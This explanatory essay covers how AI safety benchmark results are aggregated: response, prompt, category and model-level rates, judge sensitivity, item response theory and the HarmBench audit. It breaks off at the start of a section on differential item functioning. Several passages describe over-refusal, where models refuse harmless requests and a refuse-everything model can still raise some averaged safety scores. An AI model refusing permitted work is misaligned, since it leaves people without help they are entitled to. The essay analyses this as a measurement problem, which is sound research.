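# Choosing the unit of analysis in AI safety evaluations, and the errors aggregation causes

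## How single responses become a safety score

The unit of analysis in an AI safety evaluation is the thing that a conclusion is about. Testers of a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to text, collect thousands of single responses and report how often the model responded unsafely, for example to requests about weapons or to all requests. A rate for one kind of request and a rate for the whole model describe different units. A person who types a question into a chat window cares about a third unit, the single exchange, and it is not obvious which of the published rates, if any, is relevant to it.

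Most of these rates come from safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts, mostly requests that a model ought to refuse. Testers send each prompt to the model, and a judge marks the response as safe or unsafe. The failure rate is the share marked unsafe. In adversarial tests, where testers try to get past the model's refusals, it is usually called the attack success rate. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the percentage of test cases that elicit the harmful behaviour. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% use pass-or-fail proportions like these as their main or only measure.

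The judge is usually a second language model working from written instructions. It takes a prompt and a response and returns 1 or 0, so the safety score depends heavily on the criterion for returning 1. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of refusals, counts a response as fulfilling the request whenever it contains substantial content that directly helps with it, even if the response opens with an apology. A response that begins "Sure" and then offers nothing useful counts as a refusal.

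A judge's mistakes affect every rate calculated from its marks. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) kept the responses of six models fixed and reworded only the judge's instructions, in 12 versions. The harmful-response rate of one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions. Errors can also differ between models. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which two systems both truly fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The expected measured failure rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more failures than it wrongly reports for the first system and does the reverse for the second. Changing the unit of analysis does not correct such errors. The rest of this section assumes the judge's marks are correct, to isolate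 the effects of aggregating them.

### From the response up to the model

SORRY-Bench shows most of the levels. Xie and colleagues assembled ten unsafe requests for each of 44 harm categories, which are the benchmark's labels for kinds of harmful request, such as fraud or self-harm. They then altered each of these 440 base requests in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, persuasive framing, ciphers and translation, which added 8,800 prompts. A base request and its 20 variants form a prompt family of 21. Each response therefore belongs to a prompt, each prompt to a family, each family to a category, and each category to the benchmark. A complete set of results belongs to one model. If testers send the same prompt more than once, the repeated attempts add a level below the prompt. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced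 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, calls the prompt a "test item" and each attempt at it a "trial".

The Stanford AIMS Lab points out in its textbook on AI measurement that tests of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) evaluate a model plus its scaffold, the surrounding software that handles tools and recovers from errors. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, treats the whole configuration as the evaluated unit, including the prompts, the stopping rule and the budget. A claim about the model alone therefore needs tests that also vary the scaffold.

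In deployment, responses belong to conversations, which may run to many turns, and conversations belong to users. Typical benchmarks have no equivalent of either level. They group prompts by harm category, which is not a way of grouping users, and the number of prompts about fraud reflects the designers' choice rather than how many people ask about it. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the benchmarks they reviewed rely on isolated, single-turn interactions. Single-turn and multi-turn tests can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in multi-turn tests. Developers sometimes test closer to real use, as when OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model on challenging requests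 drawn from production.

### What the number is an estimate of

Testers nearly always observe responses, but they draw conclusions about a category or a model. This difference is harmless as long as someone has specified what statisticians call the estimand, the quantity in the world that the reported number is meant to estimate.

Chouldechova and colleagues separate three claims that a reader can take from one comparison. Suppose one method of attack succeeds on 65% of its targets and another on 40%. The descriptive claim is that the first method succeeded more often in that test, which nobody can dispute. The inferential claim is that it would also succeed more often across the wider population of attempts from which the test is a sample. The evaluative claim is that the method is better, or that the system that resisted it is safer. This depends on the inferential claim and also requires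 the estimand to be a sensible measure of safety. Most disputes about the unit of analysis concern the step from description to inference.

A plain average can estimate more than one quantity. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a February 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across the larger population of similar questions. The best estimates of the two may be nearly the same, but generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different draw of questions would have produced a different score. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Neither quantity is the rate at which users of a deployed system meet unsafe responses,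 since prompts "similar to those in the benchmark" may be nothing like the prompts people send. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend calling a benchmark result an "empirical rate" or "observed frequency" instead of a "probability".

*Measured or Real?* (2026) distinguishes a unit, such as a benchmark item, from a replicate, which is one instance of whatever randomness the tester averages over. The target value for a unit is its mean over all replicates. Under these definitions, five responses to one prompt are five replicates of one unit. They make the estimate for that prompt more precise but add no information about other prompts.

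### Two averages

Suppose a benchmark has $M$ prompts and the testers send each one $n$ times. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the response to prompt $i$ on try $j$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The failure rate of a single prompt is its average over tries,

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} Y_{ij},$$

and the item average is the mean in which every prompt counts equally:

$$R_{\text{item}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \hat p_i .$$

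Now sort the prompts into $K$ categories, with $m_k$ prompts in category $k$, and write $r_k$ for the mean of $\hat p_i$ over the prompts in that category. The category average is the mean in which every category counts equally:

$$R_{\text{cat}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k, \qquad\text{whereas}\qquad R_{\text{item}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{m_k}{M}\, r_k .$$

The item average and the category average differ only in how they weight each category's failure rate. The item average weights each category by its number of prompts, and the category average gives each of the $K$ categories a weight of $1/K$. The two are equal when all categories have the same number of prompts, as in the base set of SORRY-Bench, or the same failure rate.

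HarmBench's categories differ widely in size. By Zhang's count, its 400 text prompts include 100 on copyright and 22 on general harm. Copyright therefore makes up 25% of an item average and general harm 5.5%, while each would make up about 14% of an average over the seven categories. Neither weighting is inherently correct. The item average estimates the failure rate on the mix of prompts the designers assembled, and the category average estimates the failure rate on a hypothetical mix in which every kind of harm is equally common. Huang likewise says that, for coding agents, the share of 500 released tasks an agent solved and its average with every code repository weighted equally are both legitimate scores that measure different things.

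Reweighting can change scores without changing the ranking. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) applied three sets of weights to the results of 15 models on a general knowledge test with 57 subjects, which changed the scores but not the order of the models.

### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts, 25 in each of four categories: cybercrime, misinformation, harassment and self-harm. A model that generates text partly at random can respond differently to the same prompt, so the testers send each prompt five times and collect 500 responses. Five cybercrime prompts and five misinformation prompts each draw one unsafe response, and the other 490 responses are safe.

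| Unit | Units with a failure | Rate | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 10 of 500 | 2% | How often is a response to these prompts unsafe? |
| Prompt | 10 of 100 | 10% | What share of these prompts drew an unsafe response within five tries? |
| Category | 2 of 4 | 50% | In what share of the categories did any failure occur? |
| Model | 1 of 1 | "fails" | Did the model ever respond unsafely in this test? |

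All four results are correct, and a press release could use any of them. They differ because the response row is a simple proportion, while the rows below it count a unit as failed if it contains at least one failure, which makes larger units more likely to fail. The 50% is the share of categories with at least one failure, and it is easy to confuse with the average failure rate across categories. The category rates are 4%, 4%, 0% and 0%, so their average is 2%, the same as the item average.

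The 10% of prompts that failed could have done so by chance, even if they were no worse than the other prompts in their categories. If every cybercrime and misinformation prompt had a 4% risk of failure on each try, the chance that a given prompt would fail at least once in five tries would be $1-(1-0.04)^5$, or about 18%. Among 50 such prompts, about nine would be expected to fail at least once, which is close to the ten observed. The ten failures could also have come from two prompts that failed on all five tries. The response rate would still have been 2%, but the prompt rate would have fallen from 10% to 2%, and it would have made sense to examine those two prompts closely.

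The pattern across categories is much harder to attribute to chance. If the ten failing prompts were a random draw from all 100, they would fall within two categories or fewer only about once in 280 draws. The estimated failure rate for a single interaction therefore depends heavily on the category of the request. It is 4% for a request that resembles the cybercrime prompts. The harassment prompts produced no failures in 125 responses, which by a rule of thumb (three divided by the number of tries) is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.4%. The overall 2% is the right estimate for a request picked at random from the whole benchmark, but few people's requests are like that.

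Two changes to the set-up show how much the score depends on the evaluation's design. First, if the categories hold 40, 40, 10 and 10 prompts and the same ten failures are split evenly between the two small categories, the item average is still 2%, but the small categories fail at 10% each and the category average rises to 5%. If the failures are in the two large categories instead, the category average drops to 1.25%. Second, if the categories are equal again but the 100 prompts form 20 families, each a base request in five wordings, the ten failing prompts could come from as few as two families or as many as ten. The share of families with a failure could therefore be anything from 10% to 50%.

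The share of prompts that fail at least once can rise with the number of tries even when the share of unsafe responses barely changes. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran two small open models on the 5,694 prompts of *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a benchmark with 314 risk categories taken from government regulations and company policies. With five tries per prompt, 7.50% of the responses from Qwen 2.5 7B were unsafe, and 771 prompts, or 13.5%, failed at least once. In a separate run with 150 tries per prompt, the unsafe response rate was almost the same, at 7.54%, but the number of prompts with a failure roughly doubled to 1,554, or 27.3%. For Gemma 3n E4B, the unsafe response rate was 0.63% in both runs, while the number of failing prompts rose from 84 to 290. The share of prompts that fail at least once therefore means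 little without the number of tries, which an attacker can choose. Category summaries can also hide failures concentrated in a small subset of prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports such failures alongside high safety scores in every risk category.

An evaluator can compute every row of the table from the 500 marked responses, but can't recover the other rows from just one. This supports the International Network's advice that summary statistics are not enough on their own and that evaluators should keep full logs.

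### Four views and three errors

There are four main views about which unit a safety evaluation should draw conclusions about. The first is that it should be the model, because a buyer or regulator has to accept or reject a model as a whole. The second is that it should be the harm category, because a single score mixes harms that differ in kind and severity. The third is that each prompt family should count as one observation, because 20 rewordings of a request are not 20 independent pieces of evidence. The fourth is that conclusions should be about what users and attackers encounter in conversation with the deployed system, rather than about the benchmark's own units.

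These views imply different ways of handling three problems. The ecological fallacy is inferring a relation among individuals from a relation among group averages, such as assuming that a pattern across models also holds among the responses of one model. In Simpson's paradox, a comparison has the same direction in every subgroup but reverses when the subgroups are pooled, so one model could have the lower failure rate in every harm category and the higher rate overall. Leverage is how much a result can change when one observation or group is changed or removed. The related error is treating a rate as a fact about the whole model when a handful of prompts produced it.

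## The case for one score per model

The argument for drawing conclusions about the model as a whole is that safety evaluations inform decisions about whole models. A developer releases the whole model or holds it back. A company that buys access to a model can't take its responses about cybercrime and leave out those about self-harm, and a regulator can't allow only some of a model's responses onto the market.

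Some rules already judge a whole system by a single score. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is a national standard for generative AI services, in force since November 2025. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a test bank, and at least 90% of the service's responses must contain none of 31 listed risks. Purchasers can use AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes five grades, from Poor to Excellent, based on how often a chat system's responses violate the benchmark's rules. A system earns Good if it produces 0.5 to 1.5 times as many violating responses as a reference system, and Excellent only if fewer than 0.1% of its responses violate the rules. Such grades make systems easy to compare. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several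 frontier models earned Very Good or Good under standard use, and every model tested did worse against adversarial prompts.

A single score per model is also less noisy than a score for each risk, because it averages over more prompts. If a model fails on a share $p$ of $n$ independent prompts, the standard error of the measured rate (roughly, its typical distance from the true rate) is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a service that fails on 10% of the Chinese standard's 1,000 questions, that is about one percentage point. If the questions were spread evenly over the 31 risks, each risk would have about 32, and its standard error at the same failure rate would be more than five points.

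AILuminate's official test is larger, with 1,000 prompts in each of 12 hazard categories, but it has to measure much lower rates. A system with a true violation rate of 0.3% would produce about 36 violating responses to the 12,000 prompts, three times the limit for Excellent. It would produce about three in any one category, with a 5% chance of none. An evaluator can therefore be confident that the system as a whole misses the top grade, but much less confident about a single category. These figures assume that the prompts are independent, and rewordings of the same request are not independent.

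### HELM Safety's single mean

One number also lets outsiders compare models from different developers and track them over time. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models built HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, for this purpose. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which evaluators had used only 12 on state-of-the-art models by March 2024. Developers mostly reported results on a few benchmarks they had chosen themselves. Kaiyom and colleagues instead ran the same five benchmarks on 24 models.

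| Benchmark | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Multiple-choice questions that invite a social stereotype | 58,492 questions |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Short, plainly harmful requests | 100 prompts |
| HarmBench | Requests for harmful behaviour, such as fraud or harassment | 321 prompts |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Attacks from conversations in which testers sought harmful responses | 38,961 attacks |
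| XSTest | Harmless requests that look harmful, mixed with harmful ones | 450 prompts |

A model's BBQ score is the share of questions it answers correctly. On the other four benchmarks, two language models judge each response, and the score is the mean of their marks. The overall score is the mean of the five benchmark scores, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher means less risk. In the terms used earlier, this is a category average with benchmarks as the categories, so the 100 prompts of SimpleSafetyTests count as much as all of BBQ.

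Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in the original HELM Safety ranking. However, Kaiyom and colleagues wrote that HELM Safety cannot designate a model as safe, because it covers neither every risk nor any one risk in enough depth, and that the best performers were still very likely to behave unsafely. To find particular models' weaknesses, they had to look at scores on the individual benchmarks. GPT-4 Turbo did poorly on BBQ, whereas Mixtral did poorly on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests. A buyer choosing between those two models would want to know about this difference, which the mean doesn't show.

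Tracking also requires someone to keep producing the score. The software framework behind the leaderboard, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to its documentation.

### Item response theory

Some prompts in a benchmark are more informative than others, but a plain mean weights them all equally. A request that every model refuses, for example, doesn't help identify which model is safer. Designers of school and aptitude tests have long dealt with this through item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's properties together. In a safety benchmark, the test-takers are language models and the questions are prompts.

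The version in most common use here has two parameters per item. Let $x_{mj}$ be 1 if model $m$ responds safely to item $j$. Then

$$P(x_{mj}=1)=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m-b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, an unobserved trait that the fitting procedure infers from the pattern of passes and failures. The difficulty $b_j$ is the ability at which a model has an even chance of responding safely to the item. The discrimination $a_j$ sets how sharply that chance rises around that ability. If an item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, a model with ability −1 responds safely 27% of the time and a model with ability 1 does so 73% of the time. With discrimination 3, the probabilities are 5% and 95%, so a single response is much better evidence of which of the two models produced it.

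A plain pass rate is good enough when every item in the formula has the same discrimination. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) proves that the number of passes captures everything the responses reveal about ability only if there is one ability and all items have equal discrimination. When discriminations differ, the information about $\theta_m$ is in the weighted sum $\sum_j a_j x_{mj}$, and a plain count loses some of it.

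Ranking models by their plain scores usually loses little. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter formula to six safety benchmarks. The ability estimates ranked the models almost exactly as the plain scores did, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. The researchers see more benefit from the estimates among the safest models. On the AnthropicRedTeam prompts, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ran from 1.19 to 6.06. Some of that benefit is only a change of scale. On 1,000 prompts, scores of 95.7% and 99.9% mean 43 unsafe responses and one, a difference already visible in the raw counts.

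### How few prompts a ranking needs

The same theory shows which item to use next. The information that an item carries about a model with ability $\theta$ is

$$I_j(\theta)=a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\big(1-P_j(\theta)\big),$$

where $P_j(\theta)$ is the chance of a safe response. It is largest when that chance is one half. The standard error of the ability estimate is approximately one divided by the square root of the total information. Ten items with discrimination 1 that the model passes 95% of the time leave a standard error of about 1.45, which is useless if most models lie within two units of the average. Ten items with discrimination 3 and a difficulty matched to the model bring it down to about 0.21. In adaptive testing, a program picks the most informative item at the current estimate, records the response, updates the estimate and repeats.

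In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the method to eight benchmarks with 5,255 items and 192 models, from small open models to proprietary ones. They collected one response per model and item, scored it with the benchmark's prescribed judge, and dropped items that every model passed or every model failed, which left 5,067. To check the short tests, they estimated the item parameters on three quarters of the models and evaluated the tests on the rest, repeating this over 20 random splits.

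About ten adaptively chosen items reproduced the full model rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. OR-Bench-Hard measures over-refusal, which is refusing a harmless request because it looks harmful. The ten items also estimated the full scores with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones, and cost 97% to 99% less to run than the full benchmarks. These results support using one score per model, because they suggest that a benchmark's ranking doesn't depend on which several hundred prompts it happens to contain, and that a laboratory could afford to check the ranking at every stage of training.

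The short tests' success is weaker evidence that the order reflects a single trait. They had to reproduce the full benchmark's ranking, which they could do even if that ranking mixed several traits together. On HarmBench, random items worked about as well as carefully chosen ones. Spagliardi and colleagues got a correlation of 0.92 from 17 random prompts and 0.90 from 17 adaptive ones. This is probably because models differ so much on this benchmark, from 0.45 for Mixtral to 0.98 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in HELM Safety's first results, that almost any sample will put them in roughly the right order. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise found that, by 50 items, random selection estimated full scores at least as well as adaptive selection on five of their eight benchmarks.

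### One factor or several

The same study also tested whether the eight benchmarks share a trait, and the results count against a single score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated one ability per model on each benchmark, using the 134 models with a valid mark on every item. They then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few latent factors (unobserved traits along which models differ) that could explain the correlations among the eight abilities. If safety were one trait, one factor would explain most of the variance. One factor explained 47%, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The single-factor model also fitted badly, with an error index of 0.32, where analysts usually want less than 0.06.

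The authors settled on three factors. The table adds how each benchmark's responses were marked, which turns out to matter.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Marked by |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity measure; a classifier |
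| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01), so a model's position on one does not help predict its position on the other. Contextual harm had a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

One reason for caution about the factors is that benchmarks scored the same way always fall in the same group. AdvBench, like HarmBench, tests refusal of harmful requests, yet it is grouped with a health benchmark that shares its scoring method. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found a similar pattern in a larger set of results, from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. A shared scoring format predicted how similarly two benchmarks ranked the models better than a shared claim to measure the same concept. Some of the apparent variety in model safety may therefore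 come from differences in how responses are judged. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries and say they can't cleanly decide between two factors and three. They regard "at least two" as the robust conclusion, and a separate analysis of the individual responses also decisively rejected a single trait.

One split between benchmarks is hard to attribute to grading method, because language models grade all three benchmarks involved. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other, but at between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard. Models that refuse more harmful requests tend also to refuse more harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found the same opposition in their own data. Estimating two separate traits improved the prediction of individual responses more for benchmarks of refusal and over-refusal than for any other pair of concepts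 they examined.

### How refusing everything can raise the score

This opposition is a problem for any average that includes both kinds of benchmark. Six benchmarks in the study test refusal of harmful requests or over-refusal. Five test the former, with 2,732 items between them, and OR-Bench-Hard tests the latter, with 1,318. Suppose one model refuses 80% of the harmful requests on each of the five benchmarks and answers 80% of the harmless ones on OR-Bench-Hard, so its average is 80%. A model that refuses everything is useless, but it scores 100% on five benchmarks and 0% on the sixth, so its average over benchmarks is 83%, higher than the first model's.

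If every item counts equally, the second model scores 67% and ranks below the first. The order depends on whether OR-Bench-Hard gets a sixth of the weight or almost a third, and no property of the models determines which weight is right. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore argue that any combined score includes a substantive choice about how much needless refusal matters, and that evaluators should justify their weights.

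This risk applies to published scores. MLCommons concedes that a system could avoid every violation while producing nothing useful, though it expects such systems to be outliers. Of HELM Safety's five benchmarks, only XSTest directly penalises a model for refusing harmless requests. XSTest has a fifth of the weight, and part of that fifth goes to harmful prompts.

Reversing the scores on one benchmark can make an average safety score easier to estimate, but it also changes what the average measures. The raw average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard is hard to estimate from a short test because models that score well on the first two tend to score worse on the third. A ranking based on 25 adaptively chosen items had a correlation of 0.79 with the ranking by the full average. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that all three benchmarks pointed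 the same way, the correlation rose to 0.96. But the reversed average gives a model credit for refusing harmless requests, so it is a precise measure of strictness, which isn't what a buyer means by safety.

A defender of the single score can reply that it need not measure one trait. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up five signs, including heart rate and breathing. The signs need not correlate, and the total is useful because each one matters to the same decision. A safety score could be an index of this kind, in which case the factor analysis would not count against it.

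This seems right, but it makes the case depend on the choice of components and weights. HELM Safety weights five benchmarks equally, and one of them, BBQ, may not belong. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on BBQ's accuracy score, which HELM Safety uses, resemble rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks. Unlike the use of heart rate, giving a fifth of a safety index's weight to something close to reasoning needs to be justified.

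An evaluation can also keep the model as the unit but report several numbers instead of one, as the Chinese standard does. Besides the 90% requirement, the Standardization Administration of China tells testers to draw at least 300 questions that the service should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer. The service has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second. A service that refuses everything fails, because a good result on one rate can't make up for a bad result on another. Much of the case for one score is a case for making a decision about the whole model, which this standard still does while using three rates.

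### Equal abilities, different responses

More scores per model would not remove every difficulty. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also examined whether a 40-item test of ability could distinguish any two of their 134 models on at least one of eight benchmarks. It could for 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs. The other 41 pairs had abilities too close to separate on any benchmark. Of these, 24 were versions or sizes of a model from the same company, and 17 were models from different companies.

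Yet the models in these 41 pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 items per pair, about a fifth of the total, with one model's response passing and the other's failing. This is not surprising, because two models that each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts have the same failure rate whether they fail on the same 100 or on entirely different ones.

Some of the disagreement is noise, because a model's marks can change from one run to the next. When the researchers collected responses from the same models again, the median model's marks changed on 2.8% of the Do-Not-Answer items and on 25% of the TruthfulQA items, where small changes in wording can change the result of the similarity measure. If the lower figure held for every benchmark except TruthfulQA, repeat runs of one model would differ on roughly 320 items. This is a rough estimate, because the study doesn't give a figure for each benchmark,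 but it suggests that a large part of the 1,052 disagreements are real differences between models that look the same on eight scores. A company that replaced one of these models with the other would see no change in the scores, but some users would get refusals where they used to get answers, and others would get answers where they used to get refusals.

### From a ranking to a response

A model score ranks models by how often they responded safely to a fixed mix of prompts, according to a particular judge. With enough prompts, it also supports the inference that the ranking would hold on a new sample from the same mix. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) are critical of composite scores but accept that such a score can rank models by overall safety and that this is sometimes enough, though it can't show that a model is safer on a particular attribute.

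The condition about the mix of prompts and the judge matters most for models in the middle of the ranking. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) combined each of five benchmarks' prompt sets with each of their scoring methods, for 13 open models. The models at the top and bottom of the ranking mostly stayed there, and Gemma 2 was among the three safest in every combination they ranked. The order in the middle was much less stable, and one model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions. They also cite a study of scaffolds which found that results on one benchmark hardly generalised to another. A regulator who only wants to catch the worst models can therefore rely on a single score more than a buyer choosing between two mid-ranked models.

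A forecast of one response needs the prompt's parameters as well as the model's score, even if the two-parameter formula is exactly true. For a model with ability 1 and a prompt with discrimination 1, the chance of an unsafe response is about 5% if the prompt's difficulty is −2 and about 88% if it is 3. Evaluators can estimate the difficulty of benchmark items from other models' results, although Spagliardi and colleagues warn that these estimates are specific to the set of models tested. Evaluators cannot estimate difficulty this way for a request that a user has just typed, because there are no earlier results for it.

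Kaiyom and colleagues found a small example of this in the first HELM Safety results. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B each complied with a request to write an email persuading strangers to send the user money, and refused every other request in SimpleSafetyTests. One failure in 100 accurately summarizes how either model did on that benchmark, but it would have been a very poor prediction of how either would respond to the email request.

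## The case for scores by harm category

Models fail more often on some kinds of request than on others, so a person who mostly makes one kind of request needs the failure rate for that kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share one underlying model, reports how that model handled plainly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds), it responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Most of this gap came from requests about illegal substances. The new model responded harmlessly to 99.90% of child safety requests.

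The overall failure rate of 5.33% is therefore about 50 times too high for child safety requests and probably too low for requests about drugs. If the 16 areas had equal numbers of prompts, the new model's failure rate on illegal substances would have to be at least 13 points higher than Opus 5's for that area to account for more than half of the 1.67-point gap. A difference that large would matter to a clinic that advises drug users but might not matter to a tutoring company.

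An overall rate also combines failures that differ in kind. In one drug scenario, the model declined to name an injection dose but then explained in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic graded conservatively and counted many responses like this as failures, even when they discouraged drug use. Each one counts as much in an overall rate as a response that helps someone plan an attack. For its multi-turn tests, Anthropic wrote separate grading rules for each risk area and warns readers not to compare scores across areas, so it is hard to see what an average of those scores would mean.

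### Reporting since 2023

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, made an early version of this argument about AI in general. One of their examples was a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. They asked researchers to break results down by any feature likely to affect performance, explain how they aggregated them, and publish the result for every test item. According to an analysis they cite, only 4% of papers at leading AI venues at the time reported their evaluation results in full.

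Much more item-level data is public now. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduced OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Large developers also publish safety results by category. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate scores for six risks to users under 18.

Ordinary reporting has changed less. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score. It argues that reports giving only a model, a benchmark and a score hide the level at which a claim can be defended, which for safety tests is often the risk category. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) collected results in 31 formats and found that,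 on average across formats, only 30% of entries included the number of test items. These figures measure different things from the 4%, so they don't establish a trend. The missing item counts are a particular problem for category scores, because readers can't calculate a rate's margin of error without knowing how many prompts produced it.

### An audit of HarmBench

Burnell and colleagues praised Stanford's HELM project as one of the few to publish item-level results. Stewart and colleagues later used those results to test whether refusal of harmful requests is a single trait that one score can measure. Four of the five benchmarks in HELM Safety might measure such a trait. They took the results of 81 models from the release available in June 2026.

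Three of the four benchmarks were saturated. Average pass rates on AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest were between 0.92 and 0.94, which left little variation to analyse. HarmBench's pass rate was 0.67. After two of its 400 items dropped out, Stewart and colleagues had a table of 81 models by 398 items. A response passed only if both judges gave it a perfect score.

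The researchers then fitted several versions of item response theory to four-fifths of the responses and used each version to predict the remaining fifth. They repeated this for five different splits of the data. They measured the error as log-loss, the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the fitted version gave to the actual outcome. A lower log-loss means better predictions. Predicting a 67% chance of a pass every time would give a log-loss of about 0.63.

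| Version | Log-loss on hidden responses |
|---|---|
| Best version with one factor | 0.322 |
| Two to ten factors, with no grouping of items set in advance | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Three factors, by type of request | 0.258 |
| Seven factors, by harm category | 0.255 |

The three-factor version beat the best one-factor version in all five splits, raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 72% to 77%. This is strong evidence that HarmBench measures more than one trait, but the improvement is moderate. One trait per model, together with the items' own parameters, already achieves about four fifths of the three-factor version's gain over the constant 67% guess.

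The three factors also correspond to types of request rather than harm categories. The 199 standard items ask for something harmful directly, the 99 contextual items embed the request in a longer scenario, and the 100 copyright items ask the model to reproduce protected text. Grouping items by HarmBench's seven harm categories predicted the hidden responses about equally well but needed 324 more parameters, so Stewart and colleagues prefer the three types. The audit is therefore better evidence against a single HarmBench score than for scoring by harm category.

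Splitting scores by deployment set-up, as well as by harm, may also matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) proposes a table of safety rates by benchmark and by deployment set-up. When software divided each task into pieces and merged the results, models' safety rates on TruthfulQA were 1 to 38 points lower, depending on the model. The paper also estimates the reliability of a composite of four benchmarks at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to show whether the composite is reliable.

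In the HarmBench audit, models' abilities on standard and contextual items had a correlation of 0.79, but copyright ability had correlations of only 0.45 and 0.60 with those two. Stewart and colleagues give the plausible explanation that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with whether it classifies a request as harmful.

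Copyright alone might have explained the whole result, so the researchers repeated the analysis without it. Two factors still predicted better than one in all five splits, with a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293. That gain of 0.015 is less than a quarter of the 0.064 gain with copyright included. The one-factor version in this comparison was also simpler than the one that had done best on the full data, and a better one might have narrowed the gap. The researchers say the follow-up doesn't establish two distinct traits. It seems safe to report copyright separately, but the case for splitting the rest of HarmBench is weaker.

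### Differences between developers

If HarmBench measured a single trait, two models with the same ability would have the same chance of passing any given item, whichever company built them. Psychometricians call a violation of this rule differential item functioning. The test compares only models of equal estimated ability, so a difference in average safety between two companies is not enough to show it.

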